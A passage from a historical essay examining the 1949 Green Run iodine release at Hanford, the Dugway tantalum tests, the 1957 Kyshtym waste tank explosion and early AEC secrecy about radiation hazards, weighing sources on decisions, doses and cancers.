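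Healy said the plan called for fuel cooled for 20 days and that operators had loaded 16-day fuel without his knowledge, which would explain part of the excess. The title of the 1950 report, *Dissolving of Twenty Day Metal at Hanford*, supports his account. Heeb's formula for the iodine in spent fuel also supports it. By that formula, one ton cooled for 20 days would release about 3,900 curies, very close to the prediction, though the match depends on assuming a one-ton batch. But four days of extra decay changes the iodine by a factor of only 1.4, so the loading error cannot account for the whole excess.

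### The weather and the night of the release

The plan set strict weather conditions. It required a temperature inversion, which would keep the gas aloft but low enough for an aircraft to follow, and a light to moderate wind from the west or southwest. It ruled out rain, fog and low cloud, and the plume had to be well diluted before any of it touched the ground. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* credits the safety staff with writing the conditions. They were meant to help the aircraft, but they resembled the plant's normal rules for protecting the ground nearby, so the two aims were mostly compatible.

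The Air Force wanted the release to peak at dawn, probably to suit its flights, while Health Instruments preferred midnight, when it expected an inversion. Healy, of Health Instruments, remembered telling the operators to start the dissolver at about ten at night, which seems closer to his group's preference.

By then he had postponed the run for at least two days because of the weather, and he worried that more delay would spoil the experiment by letting the iodine decay. Another two days would have reduced the iodine by only about 16 percent. If the fuel was four days fresher than he believed, he could have waited four more days and still had as much iodine as he thought he was releasing. This production pressure was unusual because the iodine's half-life set the deadline, without anyone needing to press him.

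A meteorologist gave Healy a reasonable forecast, and he went ahead. At first the wind carried the gas north over thinly populated country. At about two in the morning the wind died, then reversed and blew down the river towards Richland, Pasco and Kennewick. The noble gases generally leave the dissolver first and the iodine later, so the change came at a bad time. Healy tried to get the Air Force lieutenant out of bed to send up the plane, but the lieutenant preferred to wait until morning. Healy mentions no attempt to stop the dissolver in his account. It may have been too late to do so, since the fuel was already in acid, and the plan does not seem to have included a way to stop the release once it began.

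The plume hung over the area for several days until a storm front dispersed it. Iodine settled on the ground around the plant, and workers who walked through it set off the radiation counters at the doors. Healy said that every manager in the place was calling Parker, and that he himself could not return to his office near the separation plants for two weeks.

Staff found iodine on vegetation at up to 400 times the level they considered safe for livestock over the long term. The National Park Service gives a figure of 600 times for Kennewick. Readings in animal thyroids reached about 80 times the permitted concentration. Both limits were for constant contamination, but iodine-131 decays. An animal whose thyroid started at 80 times the limit and took in no more iodine would receive, at most, about the dose of two and a half years at the limit, which is still large for one night's release.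 GAO reports up to 800 picocuries per gram on vegetation in Richland, well above the 50 at which modern Environmental Protection Agency guidance would keep food off the market.

### Who decided to go ahead

GAO reported different accounts from two AEC contractor officials who had been responsible for the test, but did not name them. One said contractor officials had judged the weather acceptable. The other said the AEC had not wanted to proceed and the Air Force had decided to go ahead anyway.

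Healy gave his account under his own name. When an interviewer asked in 1994 who had decided to go ahead that night, he answered, "Me," and he said there had been no pressure from the Air Force. He also warned that his memory was fallible, with good reason, since he at first misdated the Soviet test to 1959 and said a colleague, Carl Gamertsfelder, had once rightly corrected him about an earlier episode.

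How the plant worked lends some support to Healy's account. GAO notes that Health Instruments had day-to-day authority over when operators could process fuel. Gamertsfelder described the job more modestly to the Department of Energy, as advising the people who ran the plants on whether it was a good time to dissolve fuel. Under either arrangement, Healy would have been on the telephone that night. But he may also have been the first of GAO's two witnesses, in which case the two accounts that agree both came from him.

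Healy's evidence is also limited because he chose the night of the experiment but did not decide whether to hold it. Parker told him it was going to happen, and he could only guess that the AEC, General Electric and the Pentagon had approved it. As a junior official, he could truthfully say that nobody pressed him even if the Air Force was pressing his superiors. The second GAO witness may have been describing an argument Healy never heard, but an anonymous recollection more than forty years later cannot establish that the argument took place.

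The 1950 report is much better evidence for the measurements than for the decision. Healy and D. E. Jenne wrote it, and Jenne was almost certainly the meteorologist who had supplied the forecast. They recorded that the aircraft had detected the gas more than 100 miles away despite what they called the worst possible weather for such a test. When officials later declassified the report, they at first blacked out the statement that the weather had not turned out as predicted.

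In his report for December 1949, Parker called the risk to personnel "negligible". But he added that his divisions "would resist" a repetition, because the contamination had come close to significant levels and had spread differently from the forecast.

Whittemore took the remark as a hint that Health Instruments had been asked to approve the run and had discussed its dangers beforehand. Ruth Macklin, a bioethicist on the committee, asked whether Parker might have had some other reason, and Whittemore conceded that an overworked division might have resented the extra work. This is unlikely, because Parker's own explanation was about contamination and failed predictions. His words are firm evidence of what he thought after the release, but weak evidence of what he had said before it. They also suggest that the decision was not his alone, since he would not have needed to talk of resisting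 if he could have vetoed the run.

Parker was willing to argue with managers. Gamertsfelder recalled that Parker had refused to work for anyone responsible for producing plutonium, and had begun lobbying for longer cooling as soon as his staff learned how much iodine was going up the stack. But Healy knew of no objection from Parker before the Green Run. Perhaps Parker objected in a meeting Healy did not attend, but it is at least as likely that he thought the release would be safe.

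### Why the release looked acceptable

The staff were used to larger releases. The predicted 4,000 curies was not much more than an average day's release in October 1945, the worst month. Healy was still making this comparison in 1994, although he greatly underestimated the earlier total. The AEC's advisers had already rejected wartime levels of risk by the time of the Green Run, but people who had worked through the wartime releases naturally still used them for comparison.

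Iodine also seemed less dangerous than some other fission products. Doctors could treat most thyroid cancers, and Healy recalled that the permitted dose to the thyroid was 30 rem a year, twice that for other organs. Parker worried more about animals grazing on contaminated plants than about people. Neither he nor Healy had yet recognized the danger from milk. Healy said that if they had, Parker would have fought the Green Run and it would never have taken place. This is a generous view of his old superior, but much weaker grounds were enough to turn Parker against repeating the operation. The season probably limited the harm, since cows eat little fresh grass in December.

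The staff could have made better use of what they knew. Healy later calculated the iodine concentrations in Richland, Kennewick and Pasco using standard gas dispersion equations, based on theory from the 1930s, and most of his results came within a factor of two of the measurements. He could have made the same calculation in November for a wind blowing towards the towns, and Parker could have compared the results with his limits. GAO found no sign that anyone had estimated doses to people off the site, even after the test. When Jay Katz, a physician on the committee, asked whether the documents showed any concern about effects on human beings, Whittemore answered that those found so far did not, although nearly all of them dated from after the release.

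The intelligence value of the test was doubtful too. Plutonium plants release too little gas for aircraft outside Soviet airspace to detect, and flying inside it would have been dangerous. ACHRE found no mention of the Green Run in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on detection methods mentioned it only in a list of times staff had used a particular instrument. The report's discussion of how to find a plutonium plant relied on Hanford's routine environmental surveys, which Parker's staff had been making anyway.

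### The safety panel at Dugway

While Hanford was preparing the Green Run, the Army's Chemical Corps was testing radiological weapons, meant to scatter radioactive material and make land temporarily uninhabitable, at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert. In 65 tests between 1949 and 1952, the Corps spread about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum as dust, particles and pellets.

The Corps had set up a panel of outside experts in May 1949 to advise it on hazards to civilians, including risks to water, crops and livestock. The Corps remained responsible for the safety of its own workers. The panel's chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was a Berkeley physician and researcher who strongly supported radiological warfare research. At about this time, while the government was still choosing the panel's members, a memorandum for President Truman described the risk of the tests as negligible and mentioned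 that a group of recognized authorities would review them.

Hamilton was willing to disagree with the Corps, however. Months before the panel met, he objected to using tantalum-182, which has a half-life of about 117 days, and proposed gold-198, which has a half-life of 2.7 days. After a month on the ground, about 84 percent of the tantalum would remain, compared with less than a thousandth of the gold. The Corps used tantalum anyway, mainly because existing plants could make it.

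At its first meeting, on 2 August 1949, the panel accepted the program on condition that it could review the results of the first two tests. According to ACHRE, Hamilton's agreement relieved the program's organizers, so they had evidently thought he might refuse. Karl Morgan, the head of health physics at Oak Ridge, was among the members who feared that radioactive dust would blow around and beyond such a dry site. He proposed monitoring the dust from the air with equipment from the Oak Ridge flights, and the Corps expanded its surveys over the following years.

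Albert Olpin, president of the University of Utah, pointed out that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters were combing the state and might wander onto the site. Hamilton's response showed his divided loyalties. He thought the health danger was relatively slight and worried that public attention would damage the program.

The first two bombs scattered tantalum over areas about 50 percent larger than planners had expected, according to GAO. The panel let the tests continue, partly because surveys showed that the contamination still covered a limited area. Its members raised the dust problem again in 1952, when the Corps proposed a test with 100,000 curies. Hamilton reported unusually radioactive patches of ground and trucks throwing up contaminated dust. The Corps then did its own study and concluded that the hazard was relatively slight. Hamilton supported the larger test and was greatly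 disappointed when officials canceled it in 1953, apparently because of its cost and a lack of military interest.

ACHRE concluded that a supporter of a program should ideally not chair its safety panel and that Hamilton's enthusiasm raised questions about his impartiality. It also found that the panel as a whole had apparently dealt with serious public health issues responsibly. That seems a fair judgment of the members' conduct. Their influence is harder to assess, because the Corps adopted the monitoring they wanted but kept the isotope their chairman had opposed. The panel had an advantage over Parker's staff because it could make its approval depend on the first results, while Parker could object to a repetition only after the iodine was on the ground.

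### What the 1995 committee found

The Green Run became public in 1986, after activists persuaded the Department of Energy to release 19,000 pages of Hanford records. Readers noticed the odd name in the safety staff's periodic reports. Whittemore observed that a search for the word "experiment" would have missed it, because the documents called it a specially requested dissolving. Further research found several hundred secret releases between 1944 and the 1960s. ACHRE found no evidence that officials had intended any of them to study the effects on nearby communities.

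Most of the releases took place at Los Alamos, where scientists exploded 244 bomb assemblies containing radioactive lanthanum between 1944 and 1961. They used the radiation to check whether the explosives were compressing the core evenly. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, wrote in October 1944 that the laboratory's director should decide whether to take such risks with the chemists who handled the lanthanum. In August 1946 he called their exposures "excessive" and recommended stopping the tests until the laboratory had found a replacement for each chemist. The laboratory suspended the tests, reviewed whether it still needed them, and resumed them in December. It is unclear whether the chemists' working conditions had improved.

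People outside the laboratory got less attention. Systematic weather forecasting began only in 1949, after more than 120 tests. The laboratory then fired only when the wind was blowing away from the town of Los Alamos, usually towards the thinly populated country to the north and east. The San Ildefonso pueblo was about eight miles downwind.

ACHRE estimated the cancers to expect from the main releases.

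| Release | Material | Expected cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine operations at Hanford, 1945–1947 | 700,000 curies of iodine-131 | 1.6 among 3,200 people |
| Los Alamos tests, 1944–1962 | 250,000 curies of lanthanum-140 | 0.4 among 10,000 people |
| Green Run, 1949 | 8,000 curies of iodine-131 | 0.04 among 30,000 people |
| Dugway tests, 1949–1952 | 13,000 curies of tantalum-182 | Unknown |

The comparison is rough because the Hanford estimate counts cases of thyroid cancer, while the Green Run estimate is listed under fatal cancers. An expected 0.04 deaths means about one chance in 25 that the Green Run killed anyone. The National Park Service blames the Green Run and Hanford's other releases together for increased cancer rates among downwinders. If radiation from Hanford made a particular person ill, the routine releases are a far more likely source than the Green Run.

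In its conclusions, ACHRE gave more weight to the secrecy, which had prevented people from protecting themselves and made them lose trust in the government. It also concluded that officials of the time did have a standard to judge by. They understood their duty to limit risk and weigh it against the benefit, and for the Green Run they could have used Hanford's own guidelines for routine releases.

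The committee asked whether something like the Green Run could happen again and answered with a "qualified yes". By 1995, environmental laws applied to secret programs, but officials could still invoke national security to restrict or avoid the public review those laws depended on. The committee wanted some substitute for public scrutiny whenever an agency classified its assessment of a project's environmental effects. The Dugway panel had been an early attempt at outside review of a secret program, although the Chemical Corps set it up to review tests the Corps itself wanted to carry out.

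## Preventing and reporting an accident in secret: the Kyshtym explosion of 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste at Mayak exploded and threw out about 20 million curies of mixed fission products, a tenth of which drifted beyond the plant. For comparison, the Green Run deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town shown on Soviet maps, which omitted Mayak's closed city. Mayak's dosimetrists measured the fallout within hours, but a ministry committee from Moscow decided which villages to evacuate, and the nearest ones waited at least a week. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

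### How the tank dried out and exploded

Mayak extracted plutonium by dissolving fuel in nitric acid and treating the solution with acetate, a process that Western plants never used. The waste therefore contained nitrate and acetate salts as well as fission products. From 1953 the plant kept its most radioactive waste in twenty stainless steel tanks, each holding at least 250 cubic meters, in underground concrete vaults. Fission products give off heat as they decay, so the tanks needed constant water cooling.

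*Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (Kosenko, 2010), by a physician at a Chelyabinsk clinic that treated people exposed by Mayak, describes early problems with the cooling. The tanks at first stood in water. As the waste evaporated, the tanks grew lighter and floated upward, which broke their seals and let radioactive liquid into the cooling water. Later the water circulated between the tank and the vault wall. Each tank was supposed to have instruments for temperature and liquid level, but several of these failed in the first years.

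According to Kosenko's dates, operators put 256 cubic meters of waste into tank 14 between 9 March and 10 April 1957. Without enough cooling, the water boiled away and left 70 to 80 tons of salts at 330 to 350°C. By a rough calculation, the fission products were giving off about 80 kilowatts of heat when the tank exploded. That much heat could boil off 200 tons of water in about ten weeks if none escaped, and the tank exploded nearly 25 weeks after operators finished filling it.

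Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, reproduced the reaction with samples of about a tenth of a gram. Hot sodium nitrate gives off oxygen, which burns the acetate. A mixture with 30 percent acetate by weight reacted violently at 385°C and released 620 kilojoules per kilogram, while one with 10 percent reacted slowly and released 83. The salts in the tank were probably a little too cool to react on their own. Kabakchi and colleagues blame a spark from a faulty monitoring instrument, though a hot spot inside the salt might also have set them off.

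The ministry's technical committee put the force of the explosion at 70 to 100 tons of TNT, but Kabakchi and colleagues calculated 2.4 to 4.1 tons for 30 tons of dried salt, and cite another estimate of 5 to 10. The ministry's figure looks far too high, since it would make the salt about as powerful as TNT, ton for ton. At 620 kilojoules per kilogram, even 80 tons of salt would release only about as much energy as 11 tons of TNT.

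### What the staff knew about the tank

In 1956, according to Kabakchi and colleagues, the plant shut off a faulty heat exchanger on one of the tanks. The design left no way to repair it. Plant specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would remain stable without cooling, and nobody tried to restore the cooling for more than a year.

This is the closest thing on record to a safety assessment of the tank, and the evidence for it is weak. Kabakchi and colleagues take the remark about the error from a Washington Post report of July 1989, and they do not say who made the calculation or whether anyone checked it. Their dates are also hard to reconcile with Kosenko's. If both are right, operators poured fresh, hot waste into a tank that already had no cooling, which would be a worse mistake than leaving old waste in it. Or the cooling may have failed only in 1957, as a few months would have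 been enough for the tank to dry out. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2023), a chemical engineering journal, reports only that the fault had gone unrepaired for a considerable time.

There is no documented warning about tank 14 from a dosimetrist or anyone else before the day it exploded. If the 1956 story is right, some staff knew the cooling was off and probably trusted the calculation. Explosives specialists might have caught the error. A 1960 Soviet textbook covered the temperatures at which sodium nitrate begins to react with organic material. Compartmentation may have kept such specialists away from the waste tanks, but this is a guess.

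Slavsky, the minister, told the Party's Central Committee that the main culprits were the head of the radiochemical plant and its chief engineer, who he said had grossly violated the rules for storing waste. Mayak's director, M. A. Demyanovich, lost his post. The managers may well have broken the rules, but someone had also approved a heat exchanger that could not be repaired. Slavsky's own ministry was responsible for the design, so he had an interest in blaming the people who ran the tanks.

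Kosenko writes that the enterprise existed to make plutonium and treated waste storage as a secondary concern. This is believable, but neither she nor Kabakchi and colleagues describe managers weighing a repair against output. The evidence for production pressure is therefore weaker here than for the reactor repairs of 1948.

### The first night

At about three in the afternoon on 29 September, the duty technician, V. I. Komarov, noticed a lot of yellow smoke coming from the tanks. The staff suspected an electrical fault, so four workers in gas masks went down into the service corridor and felt their way through the smoke. They found nothing wrong with the wiring, but the corridor was very hot. They turned on the ventilation and came out. Two Russian historians whom Kosenko cites write that the crew took no radiation readings and were not worried by the smoke or the heat. It was probably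 too late to save the tank, but a working thermometer would have given them a reason to clear the area.

The tank exploded at 4:22. The blast tore off its 160-ton concrete lid and destroyed the lids of two neighboring tanks. Nobody on the crew was seriously hurt.

The explosion blew in the windows of barracks about a kilometer away, and some soldiers ran for their weapons because they thought a war had started. The duty officer happened to command the regiment's chemical defense service. He guessed that there had been a radioactive release and sent the men indoors, where they covered the broken windows and poured water on the floors to keep down the dust. He also stopped the canteen from serving food. He did this on his own authority, but moving the regiment required permission from Moscow. The soldiers left about ten hours after the explosion, in open trucks and on foot. By the end of the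 first day, officials had also evacuated 1,002 prisoners and 98 staff from a labor camp three kilometers away, under the plume.

Some guards stayed behind. Vasily Utkin, then a young conscript, wrote to Kosenko's clinic in 1992 that his unit had guarded sites near the explosion for two days without relief or food.

Mayak's dosimetrists worked through the night, mapping the contamination at the plant and following the plume for 105 kilometers. A hundred meters from the explosion, the dose rate was over 100,000 microroentgens a second. The roentgen is an older unit of exposure, and one roentgen of gamma rays gives the body roughly one rad. At that rate a person would have received 400 rad, which is often fatal, in a little over an hour.

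The next day they gave Demyanovich readings from outside the plant. He did not believe the figures could be so high and asked for new measurements. In Berdyanish, a village 12.5 kilometers from the tank, the radiation level was almost 400 microroentgens a second, or about 35 roentgens a day for someone outdoors. That daily dose was more than Mayak's 1949 annual limit for workers.

Slavsky at first suspected a nuclear explosion. He later said that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, telephoned him that evening, cursed him and pointed out that guests from all over the world were due in a month for the fortieth anniversary of the revolution. Slavsky may have embellished the story, but it suggests that Khrushchev was worried about embarrassment abroad from the first evening.

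### Moving the nearest villages

A technical committee from the ministry arrived about three days after the explosion, and officials approved an emergency program on 2 October. The program included evacuating the nearest villages, but Slavsky's committee hesitated over whether to carry out the evacuation. Residents of Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikayevo, most of them Tatars and Bashkirs, left between 7 and 14 days after the explosion.

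Iran Khaerzamanov, who lived in Berdyanish, described the evacuation to a reporter fifty years later. Officials gathered the villagers the day after the explosion but did not openly discuss the danger. They moved people from the western half of the village to the eastern half, apparently hoping that this would be enough. Soldiers began shooting the livestock, and a rumor spread that they would shoot the people next. To prevent a panic, Khaerzamanov and some neighbors persuaded the commander to let them kill the animals themselves. On about 12 October trucks took the villagers away. The villagers handed over their clothes to be destroyed, and at a bathhouse the organizers tried to force men and women to wash together, which shocked the Muslim women. Nobody had told the villagers where they would eventually live.

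Most of the evacuees' radiation dose came from the delay in moving them. Mayak's specialists calculated that residents who stayed in Berdyanish would receive about 250 rad in the first month, or roughly 8 rad a day, and nearly 850 rad in the first year. Kosenko gives an average dose of 52 rem for the people evacuated from the nearest villages. That is about six days' exposure at 8 rad a day, and the plant had its first readings within two days. The evacuation still cut the dose about fifteenfold compared with staying for the first year.

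Doctors who examined the evacuees found no acute radiation sickness. About a fifth had low white blood cell and platelet counts, but their counts were normal when doctors examined them again one to two years after the accident. The doctors could not examine people who had already died. After a dark cloud passed over the garden, Khaerzamanov's ten-month-old daughter developed diarrhea and died several days later, and he said many other small children in the village died the same way. Infections killed many babies in the region in those years, so radiation may not have been the cause, but the later examinations cannot rule it out.

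The Council of Ministers formally ordered the resettlement on 12 November, a month after the people of Berdyanish had left. In 1958 some evacuees wrote to Khrushchev that they were ill and had nothing to do but wait. The government set compensation for their lost property only after they wrote, at 400 rubles for each family member who could work and 100 for each who could not.

### Later moves, food and farmland

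Beyond the nearest villages, officials decided who should leave based on the amount of strontium-90 on the soil. They first set the limit at 4 curies per square kilometer and later lowered it to 2. The figures below are rounded, and a village-by-village count gives a smaller total of about 8,600 people.

| Days after the explosion | Villages | People moved | Average dose (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
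| 7–14 | 3 | 1,100 | 52 |
| About 250 | 7 | 2,280 | 12 in most, 44 in one |
| 330–670 | 12 | 8,300 | About 4 |

The later relocations came too late to prevent much exposure, and Kosenko reports that they reduced the dose people could have received by only 6 to 24 percent. About two-thirds of the radioactivity came from cerium-144, which has a half-life of about 285 days, and its decay product. Much of the rest decayed even faster, so most of this material had decayed by the time the last villages moved. Strontium-90 and its decay product made up only about 5 percent of the release, but strontium-90 decays so slowly that officials kept the land closed.

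Keeping contaminated food out of people's diets was the main way to reduce the dose for those who stayed. The harvest was lying in the open or under poor cover when the fallout fell, so people made bread from contaminated grain. Inspectors started work that autumn without any limits to apply. Officials in Moscow set interim standards about a month after the explosion, and the government approved provisional limits on daily intake in May 1958. Only one laboratory in the two provinces, Mayak's own, could measure radioactivity in food. Over two years, inspectors withdrew about 240 tons of potatoes, 130 tons of other crops, 100 tons of meat and 70 tons of milk, which was only 2 to 3 percent of what households in the area produced.

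Inspectors forbade people to use their wells but did not tell them why. Police guarded the closed land, but villagers continued to graze animals and cut hay there because they had no clean pasture and no one had officially told them about the contamination. Warning them about strontium in the hay would not have reduced Mayak's plutonium production, but it would have revealed that something had happened.

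Soviet officials had little experience to draw on. The Kyshtym explosion and the fire at Britain's Windscale reactor shortly afterwards were among the first accidents to spread radioactivity from a nuclear plant over a wide area, according to *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007), a summary by Norway's radiation protection authority (NRPA). Some Soviet measures worked. In 1963 officials merged small collective farms into large ones specializing in meat, banned them from growing grain and vegetables, and controlled what the animals ate. Strontium-90 in the farms' milk fell by a factor of three or four.

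Decisions about which villages to move could look arbitrary to residents. Officials moved the people of Russkaya Karabolka and bulldozed their houses into a trench, but left the people of neighboring Tatarskaya Karabolka in place. A guarded zone began 200 to 300 meters from their homes and took in most of their farmland. Some local people later described this as a genocide of Tatars. The first villages evacuated were also mostly Tatar, which counts against that explanation, but the residents left behind had received no reason they could check.

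### Cleaning the plant

Production pressure is easier to see in the cleanup than in the accident. Mayak kept running after the explosion. Fallout had heavily contaminated a second plutonium plant under construction, and the dose rate on its roof was over 10,000 microroentgens a second. The managers had never decontaminated a building, but they decided to scrub this one and keep it.

They set emergency limits of 2 roentgens a shift and 25 in total. A worker on that roof would reach the shift limit in little more than three minutes. Records for 4,264 interior troops show an average dose of 24.45 rad, almost exactly the total allowed, and 11 percent received more than 75 rad.

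Much less is known about the military builders, who did most of the work. Kosenko puts their number at 20,000 or more. At best, a team had one to three dosimeters, and many others had none. The army moved many builders to the reserves soon afterwards, and the fate of 92 percent of them is unknown. When Utkin asked Kosenko's clinic for help in 1992, doctors examined him but had no right to link his illnesses to his exposure in 1957.

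### Doses and cancers in the contaminated zone

The plume left a strip of contaminated land up to 350 kilometers long, which researchers call the East Urals Radioactive Trace. About 23,000 square kilometers, home to 270,000 people, had at least 0.1 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometer, twice the level already there from global fallout. Kabakchi and colleagues quote a lower estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometers for the same threshold. About 1,000 square kilometers had at least 2 curies per square kilometer, the official limit.

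Estimates of the highest doses differ. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of people from Mayak's closed city, gives 65 to 130 rad of external radiation for the first villages to leave. A more recent reconstruction for 21,427 residents of the zone, including those villages, puts the highest stomach dose from all sources at about 60 rad. The older figures may describe outdoor exposure, while the newer ones account for time indoors and shielding by the body. Bone marrow received more, up to 190 rad, mostly from strontium-90. Average doses were much lower, at 2.8 rad for the stomach and 7.8 rad for the marrow.

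Any individual's dose estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues were still working on the problem in 2023, in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*.

The Urals Research Center for Radiation Medicine in Chelyabinsk has followed these residents since the accident. Over 50 years, 1,039 of them died of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood and lymph). The researchers compared people with higher and lower doses and estimated that 10 rad raised the death rate from solid cancer by about 7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 14 percent. By that estimate, radiation caused about 26 of the deaths.

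This estimate is fragile because the upward trend depends entirely on the people with the highest doses, and because the researchers had lost track of 16 percent of the group and another 19 percent had moved away. An analysis after 30 years had found more cancer deaths in the zone than in clean villages nearby, but no significant link with dose. The estimate of 26 deaths also excludes the soldiers and builders who worked on the cleanup. A registry of Mayak employees who took part lists 5,029 people, about 15 percent of everyone involved, which puts the whole cleanup workforce at around 34,000, more than the number of residents in the study.

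### How the secret came out

On 6 October 1957 a Chelyabinsk newspaper ran an article about an aurora, which served as a cover story for the glow of the radioactive cloud. Officials classified their correspondence about the accident, and the staff who studied the villagers could not publish their general conclusions until 1990. Rumors still got out, and in April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper reported a nuclear accident in the Soviet Union, with a weapons test as the suspected cause.

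The CIA heard of the explosion at about the same time. According to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a news agency story from November 1977, the CIA received a report on 23 May 1958 that Soviet staff and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently spoken of an accidental atomic explosion. Shortly before the story appeared, the CIA had released 14 documents to an American citizens' group and withheld 15 others, mainly for national security reasons.

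An article by Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, prompted the request. It appeared in *New Scientist* in November 1976 and mentioned that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals. John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as science fiction. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, then described driving through an empty stretch of the Urals where only chimneys remained and road signs told drivers not to stop. Medvedev spoke to 600 people at Los Alamos in 1978 and argued with them for three hours. Most of the staff there preferred to believe that fallout from an Arctic weapons test had drifted south.

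Medvedev found his best evidence in libraries. He knew the names of three researchers who had gone to work at a secret station in the Urals, looked up their publications, and found about 70 articles on radioactivity in lakes, soil, plants and animals. The articles described the contamination as the result of deliberate experiments and did not give the location of the work.

At Oak Ridge, John Trabalka, Dean Eyman and Stanley Auerbach searched the same literature more systematically and published their findings in *Science* in 1980. They reasoned that nobody would contaminate whole lakes and forests for an experiment, or use doses that poisoned the organisms under study. They also compared maps from before and after the accident and found that more than 30 settlements had disappeared along one line. The contamination contained unusually little cesium, which suggested waste from a plant that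 had removed the cesium first. They inferred that heated nitrate waste had exploded in a storage tank. Kabakchi and colleagues give a similar explanation but identify the nitrate as sodium nitrate, while the Oak Ridge team thought it was mainly ammonium nitrate. Kosenko later looked for the article in Chelyabinsk's foreign literature library and found that somebody had torn its pages out of the journal.

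The CIA withheld evidence of the Kyshtym accident, but its own analysts seem to have misunderstood what happened. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a CIA memorandum to the agency's director, recommended against an advisory panel's suggestion to publish an unclassified account correcting exaggerated press stories. It warned that the CIA could be drawn into the American debate over nuclear power and waste storage. This partly supports the common claim that the CIA knew the truth and hid it to protect the American nuclear industry. But the memorandum also described an explosion in a waste store as "a scientifically incredible event" and treated Medvedev's account as badly mistaken. Medvedev had exaggerated the size of the release, but he was right about the cause.

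### Whether other plants could learn from it

Besides Mayak, the ministry had plutonium plants near Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk. Slavsky signed an order attributing the explosion to insufficient cooling, and it could have reached the managers of those plants, who had the clearance to read it. Neither Kosenko nor Kabakchi and colleagues mention an inspection of tanks at the other plants, so it is uncertain whether anyone acted on the order. One reason to doubt it is that the same ministry later failed to share the lessons of a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor with the staff of similar stations.

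Foreign plants had no official account of the explosion for 32 years. They did not use the acetate process, so their tanks were unlikely to contain exactly the same mixture, but nitrate can react with other fuels. In the 1950s Hanford added ferrocyanide to some of its nitrate-bearing waste tanks to settle out cesium. A dry, hot mixture of ferrocyanide and nitrate can also explode, though none of Hanford's tanks did. In 1990 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to identify the Hanford tanks most likely to release waste because of rising temperature or pressure.

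Peter Bradford, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian safety agency that succeeded the AEC, had already requested information about the Soviet accident in May 1978. The reply, in a file released by the NRC (2021), discussed whether nuclear waste could have exploded and enclosed CIA reports. According to NZPA's summary, the CIA reports released the year before were mostly hearsay about deaths and empty villages, and they left open whether a plant or a waste store had blown up. They would have been of little use to an engineer checking a tank, who needed to know the composition of the salts, their temperature and the history of the cooling system.

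Soviet specialists published a description of the accident in 1989. In 1995, Kabakchi and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet discussed in print how the reaction in the tank developed. They argued that designers of radiochemical plants should work through possible accidents before a plant opens, as designers of nuclear power stations already did.

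## Deciding what to tell the people exposed: fallout from US weapons tests

The United States began testing nuclear weapons in Nevada in 1951, and people in Las Vegas could see the flashes. The Soviet government hid the cause of the Kyshtym explosion from the villages downwind, but the AEC had to announce its tests and decide how much to say about the fallout. Its officials had already withheld information about hazards at their plants for several years and had put some of their reasons in writing.

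### Military value, public alarm and lawsuits

The most respectable reason for withholding information was military. During the war, Du Pont proposed a practice evacuation at Hanford to prepare for an accident. ACHRE quotes General Groves's reply that a drill would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project." A drill would certainly have suggested to thousands of workers that they were living beside something dangerous, but without one, they would have had to attempt their first evacuation during a real accident.

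The Defense Department raised a similar objection to the AEC's pamphlet on radioactive waste, which the AEC approved in 1949 without any figures. Neither agency seems to have begun by considering what people living near the plants needed to know.

The military value of the information is a weaker explanation for the silence about fish in the Columbia River. Neutrons in Hanford's reactors made minerals in the cooling water radioactive, and fish concentrated some of this material, mainly phosphorus-32. Officials feared that published readings would reveal plutonium output, but the Columbia was a public river, and a spy could have collected samples there. After Parker's warning in 1954, Hanford could have told anglers what not to eat without giving any figures, but officials worried that any warning would harm public relations.

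Officials wrote more openly about public opinion in their rules for classifying medical reports. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC told staff to keep secret any document about experiments with humans that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits. ACHRE acknowledges that some officials may have thought bad publicity endangered national security, but the instruction applied even to documents that contained no military secrets.

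The staff who reviewed documents at first applied the rule very broadly, and in May 1947 they were counting routine checks on plant workers as human experiments. In February 1948 Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, was still trying to get a chapter released, arguing that nothing in it was human experimentation unless measuring a man's height was.

In September 1947 Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed classifying as confidential every document with information about "known medical or public health hazards." Medical research could be unclassified only if, among other conditions, it would not cause "mass hysteria" or lead to claims against the AEC or its contractors. Holland was a physician, and his post existed partly because of these hazards. Under his rule, confirming that a hazard existed would have made it harder to disclose.

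It is unclear how much of Holland's proposal became formal policy, but until at least April 1949, insurance and public relations officials reviewed medical reports before they were released. In one review, the Insurance Branch worried that a paper might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, though it could not predict that publication would unjustifiably harm the AEC.

The rules later loosened. A presidential order of 1951 allowed classification only for national security, except for information that other laws protected. By May 1955, less than 5 percent of the AEC's medical research program was classified, according to the chairman of its medical advisory committee. But two months earlier, George LeRoy, a physician who advised the AEC on bomb test research, had told a Senate subcommittee that a considerable amount of information had still not reached doctors.

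ACHRE distinguishes between keeping a risk secret, keeping its purpose secret and keeping the technology secret. A government can hide the design of a bomb and still tell people to stay indoors. In Nevada the AEC told the public that it was testing bombs. It was harder to decide what to tell them about the fallout from particular tests.

### Wind, schedule and monitoring in Nevada

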